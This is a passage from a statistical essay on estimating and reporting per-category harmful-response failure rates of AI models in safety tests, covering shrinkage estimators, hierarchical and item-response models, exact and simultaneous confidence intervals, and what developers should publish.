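The standard method is the Fay-Herriot model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places from US census data. The analyst describes each category with one or more numbers that are available before the test, such as a 1 if the developer's policy forbids the request and a 0 if it doesn't. With one such feature, *x*ᵢ, the model is

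θᵢ = *a* + *bx*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = θᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

The true failure rate θᵢ follows a straight line in the feature, apart from a departure *v*ᵢ with variance τ². The raw rate *y*ᵢ is the true rate plus noise *e*ᵢ, which has sampling variance σᵢ². The target for each category is the regression's prediction, *a* + *bx*ᵢ, and its weight is

*w* = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + τ²).

This has the same form as the empirical Bayes weight for a common mean, but τ² now measures how far the true rates lie from their predictions. A good feature therefore makes τ² smaller and the weight on the target larger. If the feature is useless, *b* comes out near zero and the target is roughly the common mean.

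The gain can be large when categories differ a lot. GPT-4o's failure rates had an estimated standard deviation of 18 points across 14 categories, so the common mean got a weight of only 0.34 in a category with ten prompts. If some features explained three quarters of that variance, the remaining departures would have a standard deviation of 9 points and the target's weight would rise to 0.67. The best weight is also the share of the expected squared error that shrinkage removes, so the benefit would double. In practice it would be somewhat smaller, because the analyst also has to estimate *a* and *b* from 14 noisy rates.

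The early experiments show less benefit from features than this. Herlihy and colleagues studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 admissions from a set of 73,988 and estimated the system's performance for 32 groups of patients, defined by race, age and sex. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients in the sample. Their regression used these three attributes and clinical facts such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The regression, the James-Stein estimator and empirical Bayes with a common mean were all far more accurate than the raw figures, particularly for small groups, and the three performed about equally well. The regression was slightly more accurate in groups of 25 or fewer, and empirical Bayes was slightly more accurate in larger groups.

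Fogliato and colleagues, whose estimates had about 30% less squared error than raw rates on average, gave their regression more information. They tested four small language models on question-answering datasets, most of which had between 40 and 200 topics. The regression predicted accuracy on each topic from the text of its questions, the model's confidence in its answers, and the identity of the model and the task. They treated accuracy on the full dataset as the truth and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. In one version, every topic had the same number of questions. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the raw rates' error, using the median across datasets.

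| Questions per topic | Regression's prediction alone | Raw rate shrunk toward the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The prediction alone does worse than the raw rates once there are 20 questions per topic, because its bias remains while the noise in the raw rates falls. The weighted average does better than the raw rates at every size, but this isn't guaranteed in other datasets. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, shrinkage raised the average squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016, because most topics had enough questions for the raw rates to be precise already, and the regression's predictions were very poor.

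Most of the features were uninformative. Removing the question text hardly changed the results, and the predictions differed between models but barely between topics within a model. So the regression gave each model something close to its own common mean, and the 30% is mainly evidence for ordinary shrinkage.

### Taxonomies

A taxonomy requires no measured features, only a judgment about which categories belong together. Many safety tests already have one. AIR-Bench 2024, for example, places its 314 categories within broader categories, and those within four domains of risk. The model gives related categories a shared effect:

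true rate = overall mean + group effect + category effect.

The analyst estimates a separate variance for each effect. Each category's estimated failure rate then shrinks toward its group's mean, and the group's mean shrinks toward the overall mean.

Suppose a group of five related categories has ten tests per category and an average raw failure rate of 35%, while the overall mean is 15%. True failure rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between groups and 5 points between categories within a group. The estimate for the group is then about 30%. A category in that group with a raw rate of 20% gets an estimate of 29%, because two failures in ten looks like good luck given the group's higher rate. Shrinking toward the overall mean would have given 17%.

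Using the taxonomy makes an estimate worse when a category is unlike the others in its group. If a category in an average group has a raw rate of 50%, shrinking toward the group mean gives an estimate of 21%, while shrinking toward the overall mean gives 32%. The group estimate is lower because the small spread within groups makes the shrinkage stronger. AIR-Bench's mixed results on hate speech show that groups aren't always uniform.

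The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published software that fits models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) nests each benchmark within a domain, such as coding, and each domain within a model's overall performance. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. The paper's worked examples concern accuracy and have no known true values to compare with, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how much it improves the estimates.

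In those examples, the prior for the spread between domains favors standard deviations of around 0.1 in log-odds, which would matter a great deal in a safety test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds, and that was enough data to easily override the prior. Ten tests would not be enough, because near a failure rate of 10%, a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds is less than one percentage point and implies a weight of about 0.99 on the mean. Anyone who reuses this model for harm categories should first choose a much wider prior.

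*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that uses the same software, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. It again measures task performance, on an agentic benchmark in which models carry out tasks with many steps. The hierarchical models' estimates changed least when there was less data. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the results. Stability is weaker evidence than accuracy, though, because an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

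Some results belong to two groups at once. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 by policy area and language, the estimate for fraud in one language could draw on the results for fraud in other languages and for other policy areas in the same language. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this kind of table and applies it to groups of people defined by combinations of race, sex and age, with a separate effect for each attribute. When data were scarce, these separate effects made the estimates considerably more accurate than a single shared shift did. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly less accurate.

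Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates toward "less disparity." The same effect makes failure rates look too similar across harm categories after they are shrunk toward a common mean.

### Other results in the same categories

A Fay-Herriot regression can use another model's failure rates as the feature. If GPT-5.3's estimate for specialized advice were shrunk toward the other models' average of 53%, it would stay between 50%, its raw rate, and 53% at any weight, instead of falling to 25%.

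Khodak and colleagues tried a version in which several organizations use the same AI system and each tests it on its own data. They trained a model on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then estimated its error rate for groups of people in each of 50 other states and territories, using a tenth of the data. Also using data from the other places roughly halved the average error of these estimates in a typical state and improved them in 48 of the 50. Adding even one other dataset beat methods that used only a state's own data.

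*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, by the statisticians Sho Kawano, Zehang Richard Li and Paul Parker, reports the most informative experiment, which separates the contribution of each kind of target. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of question, using 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Phi-4 had already answered every question, so they knew the true figures. They drew 100 random samples of 932 questions each, about 27 per type, and compared each method's estimates with those figures.

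Their best outside information was each question's difficulty, measured by the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered it correctly. The taxonomy grouped the 34 types by the five benchmarks they belonged to.

| Method | Typical error | Approximate reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 8.2 points | – |
| Shrunk toward a common mean | 8.0 points | 4% |
| Shrunk using the taxonomy | 7.8 points | 9% |
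| Shrunk using difficulty | 6.7 points | 32% |
| Shrunk using difficulty and the taxonomy | 6.5 points | 37% |
| The same, with a correction for the sampled questions | 5.9 points | 47% |

Shrinking toward the common mean barely helped. Phi-4's true accuracy probably varied between types by much more than the 8 points of noise, in which case a common mean should get little weight. Most of the improvement came from using the earlier models' results.

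The correction in the last row uses the same difficulty figures differently. If the 27 sampled questions of some type were harder for earlier models than the full set of that type, phi-4's raw accuracy is probably too low, and the correction raises it before any shrinkage. A safety tester could do the same when running a random subset of a long list of prompts. The size of the adjustment should be estimated from the data. When the only outside information came from one earlier model that specialized in mathematics, adjusting by the full difference raised the typical error from 8.2 to 10.6 points. An estimated adjustment, about a third as large, gave a typical error of 8.0 points.

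These results suggest that a safety tester should look for other models' results before trying anything more elaborate. But they come from one model and concern accuracy, which may be easier to predict than failure rates. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others, while a failure rate also depends on what each developer chooses to forbid.

### Choosing a target from the data

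An analyst with a single set of results can't tell which target comes closest to the true failure rates. Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a score that estimates each method's error from the sample itself. They divide the results in every category into five parts, fit the method to four of them, and compare its estimates with the raw rates in the fifth. Those raw rates are noisy too, which makes every method look worse than it is, so they subtract an estimate of that noise.

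They tested it on satisfaction ratings from PRISM, this time with properly random samples of about 108 ratings in each of 63 groups. Across 100 samples, choosing a method by the score worked about as well as holding back half of the ratings as a separate check. The score's estimate of the chosen method's error was 1.07 times the true error on average. The separate check overstated the error by a factor of 2.6, and plain cross-validation overstated it by a factor of four.

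In the same data, adding a taxonomy did not always help, so the choice needs checking. When the only outside information was an AI judge's guess at each rating, adding a taxonomy reduced the typical error from 2.3 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the regression also used facts about each response, such as its length, adding the taxonomy increased the error from 1.5 to 1.7 points.

This validation would be much harder in a safety test with ten prompts per category. Each of the five parts would contain two prompts, so a held-out rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The noise to subtract would be far larger than the differences between the methods, so we could only tell which was better by averaging over very many categories. Kawano and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any question type whose sampled answers all had the same grade, because its estimated sampling variance was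 zero. This affected fewer than one type per sample in their study. But a harm category with a true failure rate of 5% has a 60% chance of showing no failures in ten tests, so the same rule would discard most of a safe model's results. Pooled variances or a beta-binomial version of the regression would avoid the problem.

The score also averages over categories, so it can show that one target is better than another overall, but not that the better target is right for a particular category such as weapons.

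### Evidence from safety tests

Two studies from 2026 used safety outcomes. Both rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. In its usual form, the probability that a model gives a safe answer to a prompt is

1 / (1 + exp(−*c*(*s* − *d*))),

where *s* is the model's level of safety, *d* is the prompt's difficulty, and *c* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Fitting this to many models at once is another way to use some models' results to learn about others.

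In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Most of the benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests, and the others cover truthfulness and refusal of harmless requests. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' levels of safety across benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on SORRY-Bench also tended to do well on HarmBench, with a correlation of 0.89. Both benchmarks had strong negative correlations with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

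The study then calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the remaining quarter, choosing each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. On three benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, about ten chosen prompts estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 prompts, and with 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

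This is direct evidence that earlier models' results help measure a new model's safety when very few tests are available. However, it concerns the score for a whole benchmark, not the failure rate in one category. The held-out models were also a random quarter of a list that includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so many of those held out had close relatives among the calibration models. In a post with the same title, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the team says future models will need their own calibration and validation.

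Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of categories in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They took 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items, hid a fifth of the results, and predicted them from the rest. One version of their method gave each model a single level of safety, while another gave it a separate but correlated level for each of HarmBench's seven types of harm. The best single-level version had a log-loss of 0.322 and the seven-level version 0.255, where a lower score means the method gave higher probabilities to what actually happened. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual result.

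Results for most types of harm had correlations of about 0.65 to 0.85 with one another, but those for copyright were lower, at 0.34 to 0.64. Knowing a model's result on cybercrime therefore helps a good deal in predicting its result on illegal activities, and less in predicting its result on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorized and less on whether it recognizes a request as harmful.

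A simpler division into direct requests, requests embedded in a longer passage, and copyright requests scored 0.258, almost as good as the seven types of harm. The form of a prompt may therefore be about as informative as its subject, and a taxonomy based only on types of harm could miss this. But both divisions did well partly because they put copyright in its own group. With copyright removed, separating direct from embedded requests reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

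The hidden answers were scattered at random, so each model had visible answers of every type. Predicting results for an entirely hidden category, or for a new model, would be harder. Kawano and colleagues compared shrunken accuracy estimates for single categories with the true values, but neither of these studies does the same for failure rates.

### A covariance matrix of harm categories

Ledoit and Wolf's method applies directly to correlations like Stewart and colleagues'. The 2024 SORRY-Bench results give a failure rate for each of 56 models in each of 44 categories, where failure means fulfilling the request. With categories in place of stocks and models in place of months, the sample covariance matrix describes which categories tend to have high failure rates in the same models. It has 990 distinct entries, estimated from 2,464 raw rates.

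That matrix is very noisy because it has nearly as many variables as observations. If the true eigenvalues were all 1, the sample eigenvalues would run from about 0.01 to 3.6. The matrix has an inverse, but it is nearly useless because inverting turns the smallest and least reliable eigenvalues into the largest. Shrinkage fixes this, and the constant-correlation target is a reasonable starting point because a general tendency to refuse affects most categories. A target with separate correlations within and between groups would suit a category like copyright better. With only 44 categories, linear shrinkage is the better choice by Ledoit and Wolf's rule of thumb.

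The shrunken matrix can then help to estimate a new model's failure rates. Write *C* for the covariance matrix of the true rates across models, μ for the list of earlier models' average rates, *y* for the new model's raw rates and *N* for a diagonal matrix of their sampling variances. The estimates are

μ + *C*(*C* + *N*)⁻¹(*y* − μ).

Khodak and colleagues use the same formula in a rearranged form. With a single category, it reduces to the weighted average of the raw rate and the earlier models' mean. With several categories, a surprising result in one also moves the estimates for correlated categories.

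Suppose earlier models had an average failure rate of 20% in each of two categories, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A new model fails 50 of 100 tests in the first category. Before it takes any tests in the second, its predicted failure rate there is 42%, give or take 9.5 points. It then fails two of ten tests in the second category. That raw rate and the earlier models' average are both 20%, so shrinking one toward the other would leave the estimate at 20%. The formula gives 34%, because the result in the first category suggests the model was lucky in the second.

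The first obstacle is noise in the raw rates. With only ten tests per category, the models look more different from each other than they are, which inflates every variance on the diagonal of the matrix. The noise is independent between categories, so it doesn't inflate the covariances, and the correlations come out too weak. For two categories with an average failure rate of 10% and a true standard deviation of 10 points across models, the noise nearly doubles each variance, from 0.010 to 0.018. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.44. Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage doesn't correct this, and neither would adding more models. The analyst has to subtract the average sampling variance from each diagonal entry after shrinking the matrix, and use the result as *C*. Rates near zero are also far from normally distributed, so the arcsine scale is safer than raw percentages.

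The method also needs categories in which models still differ. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects in safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three of four datasets because nearly every model passed nearly every item. If every earlier model handled a category safely, the results there have almost no variance, and the formula would predict with great confidence that the next model will be safe too, whatever its other results.

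The models are also not independent observations, because versions from one developer share training data and methods. The 56 models therefore contain less information than 56 unrelated ones would. If they were 28 pairs of near-copies, the sampling variance of each entry would be twice what the formula assumes, and the formula would shrink the matrix too little. Counting each family of related models once, or giving its members less weight, would roughly correct for this.

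New models may also follow a different pattern from old ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt of methods that predict a benchmark score from selected questions and other models' results. None of these methods consistently beat a plain random sample of questions once the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the predictions. Developers' policies also change, and a matrix from 2024 reflects what they forbade then. A fair test would fit the matrix to older models and predict newer ones. Kawano and colleagues kept to this order, since phi-4 came out after all the models they used to measure difficulty.

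The most serious problem is a model that is safe in every category except one. Suppose the new model passes all 100 tests in the first of the same two categories and fails five of ten in the second. The formula predicts 5% for the second category and reduces its raw rate of 50% to 21%. Shrinking only toward the earlier models' average would have reduced it only to 37.5%. If the failure is real, the additional information makes the estimate worse, because it comes from models whose failure rates in the two categories rose and fell together.

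But the same calculation shows that the raw rate in the second category is unusually far from its prediction. Allowing for sampling noise and the usual differences between models, the gap should be within about 16 points two times in three, but it is 45 points. A tester can use the covariance matrix to find such gaps and write new prompts for those categories, even if the shrunken estimates are too inaccurate to report.

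## What to publish for each category

The safety reports of 2026 mostly print raw failure rates, often without the number of tests used to calculate them.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's August report on GPT-5.6 gives its scores by category to three decimal places, with no counts or intervals, and mentions statistical significance only in the text. Readers can partly reconstruct the counts from the scores. The smallest test that could produce the hate scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 has 57 conversations, with zero, one and two failures respectively. One failure in 57 is compatible with a true failure rate from almost zero to 9%, so the third decimal place is meaningless.

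The missing counts also make "no statistically significant difference" hard to interpret. In the extremism test, which seems to have only 53 conversations, even a rise from three failures to eight (6% to 15%) would not have been significant under McNemar's exact test.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins of error but less detail by category. For single harmful requests, it gives the overall rate of harmless responses, with a margin of ± 0.73 points, but no rates for the 16 policy areas. For harmless requests, it gives the previous model's refusal rate as 0.01% (± 0.01%) and Fable 5.1's as 0% with no margin, although some uncertainty remains even when a test finds no refusals.

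The same card does report scores for longer conversations by category, but each category has its own grading rubric, so Anthropic warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories." In the summary of its later card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes changes by category in words and calls a small drop in the election results "within the margin of error."

OpenAI's practice varies from test to test. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak prompts, which cover biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card projects how often the model would break each policy in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

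Public benchmarks are easier to check when their design fixes the number of prompts in each category. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so anyone can convert a category's rate back into a count.

### Exact intervals and zero failures

A category's counts of failures and tests are enough to calculate an exact binomial interval, without data from other categories. The standard version is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the tests would produce this many failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which they would produce this many or more only 2.5% of the time. If the tests are independent and share one failure rate, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

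A safety decision usually depends only on how high the rate could be. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% on that side. With no failures in *n* tests, the limit is the rate *p* at which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten tests this is 26%. For larger tests it is close to 3/*n*, which doctors call the rule of three.

| Failures | Tests | Raw rate | Exact 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
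|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% | 26% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% | 39% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | 61% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% | 14% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 9% to 49% | 46% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% | 16% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests with no failures, or 473 tests with one failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% is under that limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without failing.

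These limits are too low if the tests are related. Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios, with ten conversations generated from each. If a model passed all 160 and the conversations were independent, the upper limit would be 1.9%. If every conversation in a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 16 independent tests, and the limit would be 17%. A report should therefore give the number of distinct prompts or scenarios as well as the number of answers.

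### Intervals that borrow from other categories

An empirical Bayes interval is narrower because it also uses the other categories' results. For normally distributed estimates with standard error σ and shrinkage weight *w*, the usual 95% version is

shrunken estimate ± 1.96 × σ√(1 − *w*).

With a weight of 0.62, this is 38% narrower than the interval around the raw estimate.

Confidence intervals around shrunken rates carry a weaker guarantee than ordinary ones. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the usual 95% empirical Bayes intervals have 95% coverage on average if the true values follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, average coverage can be as low as 74%, and the risk is greatest when the shrinkage is strong.

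Their robust version has the same center but allows for the bias that shrinkage adds. Measured in standard deviations of the shrunken estimate, this bias has an average square of *w* / (1 − *w*). The method finds the pattern of biases with that average square that would cause the most misses, then widens the interval enough to keep average coverage at 95% even in that case. For estimates of how US neighborhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long as the raw ones.

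But that 95% is an average over all the neighborhoods. Armstrong and his coauthors consider this reasonable, because anyone who shrinks estimates has already put average accuracy ahead of accuracy in each case. They also point out that, in their setting, intervals that guarantee 95% coverage for every unit can be at most 15% shorter than the usual ones.

Someone deciding whether one category is safe enough needs a coverage guarantee for that category, because average coverage across categories can be badly misleading. In *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, Hoff (2022) considers a 95% empirical Bayes interval with a shrinkage weight of one half. The interval contains the true value 99% of the time for a group at the mean, 78% of the time for a group two standard errors away, and 11% of the time for a group four standard errors away. Hoff adds that the outlying groups, such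 as counties with high levels of radon, are likely to be of most concern.

The earlier example of 20 categories, with a true failure rate of 40% in one and 5% in the rest, shows the same problem. If the analyst uses the beta-binomial model and knows the prior's mean and strength, the 95% intervals contain the true rate 99% of the time in the ordinary categories but only 62% of the time in the dangerous one. The average across all 20 is 97%, so the method meets the usual standard of at least 95% coverage on average.

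Suppose the developer will release the model if the 95% upper limit for the dangerous category is below 30%. (A real threshold would be much lower, but with ten tests the exact limit can't fall below 26%.) Under the empirical Bayes limit, the category would pass with two or fewer failures, which happens 17% of the time. Under the exact limit, it would pass only with no failures, which happens 0.6% of the time.

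Studies that report good coverage usually report average coverage. Fogliato and colleagues found that empirical Bayes intervals for language models' accuracy were about 20% narrower than the raw ones. Most of the empirical Bayes intervals' coverage rates, averaged over topics, were at least 90%, against a target of 95%. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) reports average coverage above 95% with intervals 15% to 50% shorter than usual, but warns that coverage can still fall short for certain subgroups.

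Hoff describes a compromise that borrows information from the other groups and keeps the exact coverage guarantee for every group. The analyst tests each possible true value against the group's own data, using a test designed to detect the alternatives that the other groups make most likely. The interval contains every value the tests don't reject. If the other groups are misleading, the interval gets wider, but its coverage stays at 95%.

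In data on 916 Minnesota homes, these intervals were narrower than standard ones in 77 of 82 counties, and the standard ones were 30% wider on average. That gain exceeds Armstrong and his coauthors' limit, probably because their limit assumes that the noise is known. The Minnesota analysis had to estimate it from each county's own homes, sometimes only two. Hoff's method also assumes normal data within each group, so failure counts from ten tests would need a different version.

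Even this compromise helps little with a release threshold, which needs only an upper limit. Standard theory shows that the exact one-sided test is already the most powerful for every alternative, apart from small adjustments for whole-number counts. So if the guarantee has to hold for one category whatever its true rate, results from other categories can't lower the limit. To lower it, the developer has to run more tests in that category.

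### Claims about all categories at once

An exact interval contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time for a category chosen in advance, but that guarantee doesn't cover a category that a reader picks out after scanning the whole table. In the example of 44 categories that all have a true failure rate of 10%, at least one will often show four failures in ten by chance. The exact interval for four failures starts at 12%, so the reader would wrongly conclude that this category's failure rate is above 10%.

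Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its category's true failure rate. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of error equally among the categories. With 44 categories, the interval for four failures in ten runs from about 4% to 87%. An interval this wide prevents the false alarm but leaves the category's true failure rate almost unknown.

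The correction is more useful for categories with no failures. In Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, the aim is a single upper limit for everything that has not yet appeared in the data. Their examples include genetic mutations and species, but the mathematics is the same for failures in *M* safety categories with *n* tests each. With a 5% risk of error, the simple limit for every category without a failure is roughly

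log(*M* / 0.05) / *n*.

This approximation works for large *n*. For ten tests in each of 44 categories, the exact version gives 49%, compared with 26% for one category chosen in advance.

The number of tests needed per category grows only logarithmically with the number of categories. With 675 tests in each of 44 categories, a developer could be 95% confident of having seen at least one failure in every category with a true failure rate of 1% or more. The number per category is just over twice the 299 tests needed for a single category, though the total is 29,700.

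Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the categories that had no failures loses the guarantee, because the results themselves determined which categories count. They derive a valid limit that adapts to the data by replacing *M* with an effective number of categories. It works best when failures have clearly appeared in many categories, which is not the case for a safe model. With 44 categories of ten tests each, their adaptive formula gives a higher limit than the simple one. They also prove that no valid method can do much better than log(*K* / 0.05) / *n*, where *K* is the number of categories without a failure. Reducing *K* from 44 to 15 would lower this limit by only 16%.

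If the number of categories is unlimited, provably no useful bound can be set before looking at the data. A bound that uses the data is possible under mild conditions, but it applies only to harms that had a chance to appear. A developer could use one on a random sample of conversations sorted by type of harm. It would not cover a harm for which a benchmark has no prompts.

### Failures too rare to sample

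Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to learn about such rates with fewer tests.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that answer. The method searches part of the tree, favoring branches that are likely to be harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability can't be lower than this sum, because unexplored branches can only add to it. If the classifier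 that labels answers as harmful is correct, this bound is certain to hold, whereas a 95% confidence limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

This is a lower bound, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. It also applies to one prompt, while a category's failure rate depends on many.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated the probability that small models would produce a particular token when given random inputs. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods never found an input that triggered the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers scored errors. When they penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, their own method beat the strongest existing one on two of three models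 and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate.

They conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on how people will use it. Their models had at most four layers, so the rankings may not carry over to large models, but the reasoning applies to failure rates too.

### A different figure for each purpose

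The table matches five common uses of safety results with the figures that suit them.

| Purpose | Figure to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a record | Failures, tests and exact interval | Anyone can check them or apply another method |
| Choosing where to test next | Probability that the true rate exceeds a set level, from a shrinkage model | It takes account of both bad results and a lack of data |
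| Comparing two models | Difference on the same prompts, with a paired test | Shrinking each model separately makes real changes look smaller |
| Clearing a release threshold | One-sided exact limit, or simultaneous limits if the claim covers every category | The guarantee holds for the category in question |
| Estimating an overall rate | Raw rates, weighted by how often people make each type of request | Noise in separate categories partly cancels |

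For an overall rate, the last recommendation assumes that use is spread over many categories. Shrinkage would bias the total if people made more requests in the categories with high failure rates. Suppose half of all requests fell in the worst category of the earlier 12-category example, where the model failed five of 20 tests, and the rest were spread evenly over the other 11. The overall estimate would be 16.8% with raw rates and 12.6% with James-Stein estimates. Running more tests in that category would work better than either method.

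Calculating an overall rate also requires prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI says its difficult conversations don't, which is presumably why its projection for GPT-5.4 started from the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model.

### Counts alone or shrunken rates

The case for publishing only counts is that outsiders can audit them. A regulator with the transcripts can confirm that a model failed five of 20 tests, but a shrunken rate also depends on the developer's choices. Six reasonable methods turned those five failures into estimates from 12.7% to 15.7%, and a plausible mistake in handling the noise produced an estimate of 8%.

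A developer could also lower the estimate for the worst category by adding other categories to the table, without changing the model or its results in the worst category. Suppose the 12-category test gained another 12 categories, each with 20 tests and a true failure rate of 10%. The James-Stein weight would typically rise from 0.62 to about 0.79, and the estimate for the worst category would fall from 15.7% to about 13%.

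A developer can also manipulate counts by merging categories. If the worst category had five failures in 20 tests, merging it with one that had none in 20 gives five in 40, which halves the raw rate. Outsiders can detect this only if the developer publishes the list of categories before testing.

The argument for publishing shrunken rates is that readers will otherwise mistake noise for real differences. Readers can tell from an interval of 9% to 49% that the 25% is unreliable, but not that the true rate is more likely to be in the lower part of that range. If the categories are exchangeable, the James-Stein estimates imply about three failures in 20 new tests for the worst category, and about one for each category that had no failures. A reader of the raw table would expect five and zero. Medicare's committee of statisticians defended shrinkage on similar grounds.

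A developer who publishes only one of the two, counts or shrunken rates, should choose the counts. Readers can use them to calculate shrunken rates by any method that needs no other data, but they can't recover the counts from shrunken rates alone.

### Publishing both

A developer could instead publish the counts, intervals, shrunken rates and weights together. The table shows these for five of GPT-5.3's 14 categories from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. The last column gives the gap between the raw rate and the common mean, divided by the standard deviation expected from sampling noise and ordinary differences between categories.

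| Category | Failures / tests | Exact 95% interval | Weight on the mean | Shrunken rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized advice | 5 / 10 | 19% to 81% | 0.66 | 25% | 3.0 |
| Privacy | 2 / 10 | 3% to 56% | 0.66 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Defamation | 2 / 12 | 2% to 48% | 0.61 | 14% | 0.4 |
| Sexual content | 4 / 25 | 5% to 36% | 0.43 | 14% | 0.4 |
| Elections | 0 / 10 | 0% to 31% | 0.66 | 8% | −0.9 |

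For four of these categories, the extra columns work as intended. They discourage readers from treating elections as perfectly safe or privacy as much worse than defamation. But specialized advice has a raw rate of 50% and a shrunken rate of 25%, and the exact interval contains both. The weight shows how far the estimate moved, but not whether it should have. The gap does show the problem, because a category three standard deviations from the mean probably doesn't belong with the others.

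A simple rule would be to withhold the shrunken rate for any category with a gap above two until testers have tried new prompts. In the example of 20 categories, this rule would catch the dangerous category when it had three or more failures, which would happen about 83% of the time. It would also have about a 20% chance of flagging at least one ordinary category, which would require a few dozen extra prompts. In the 17% of cases where the rule missed the dangerous category, that category would have two failures or fewer and look ordinary in every column. Only the exact interval would show that its true rate could still be high, since the interval reaches 31% even with no failures.

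Publishing two estimates lets people quote whichever suits them. A developer could put the shrunken rate of 25% in its announcement and leave the raw 50% in an appendix. To limit this, the developer can, before running the tests, choose the shrinkage method, target and categories and state which figure will be the headline. In a safety record, the headline should be the count of failures, with the shrunken rate labeled as a prediction for new prompts of the same kind.

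Some tables should have no column of shrunken rates. If each category has its own grading rubric, as in Anthropic's longer conversations, a common mean has no clear meaning. And if a test has only a handful of categories, the shrinkage weight is too uncertain to support a single shrunken figure.
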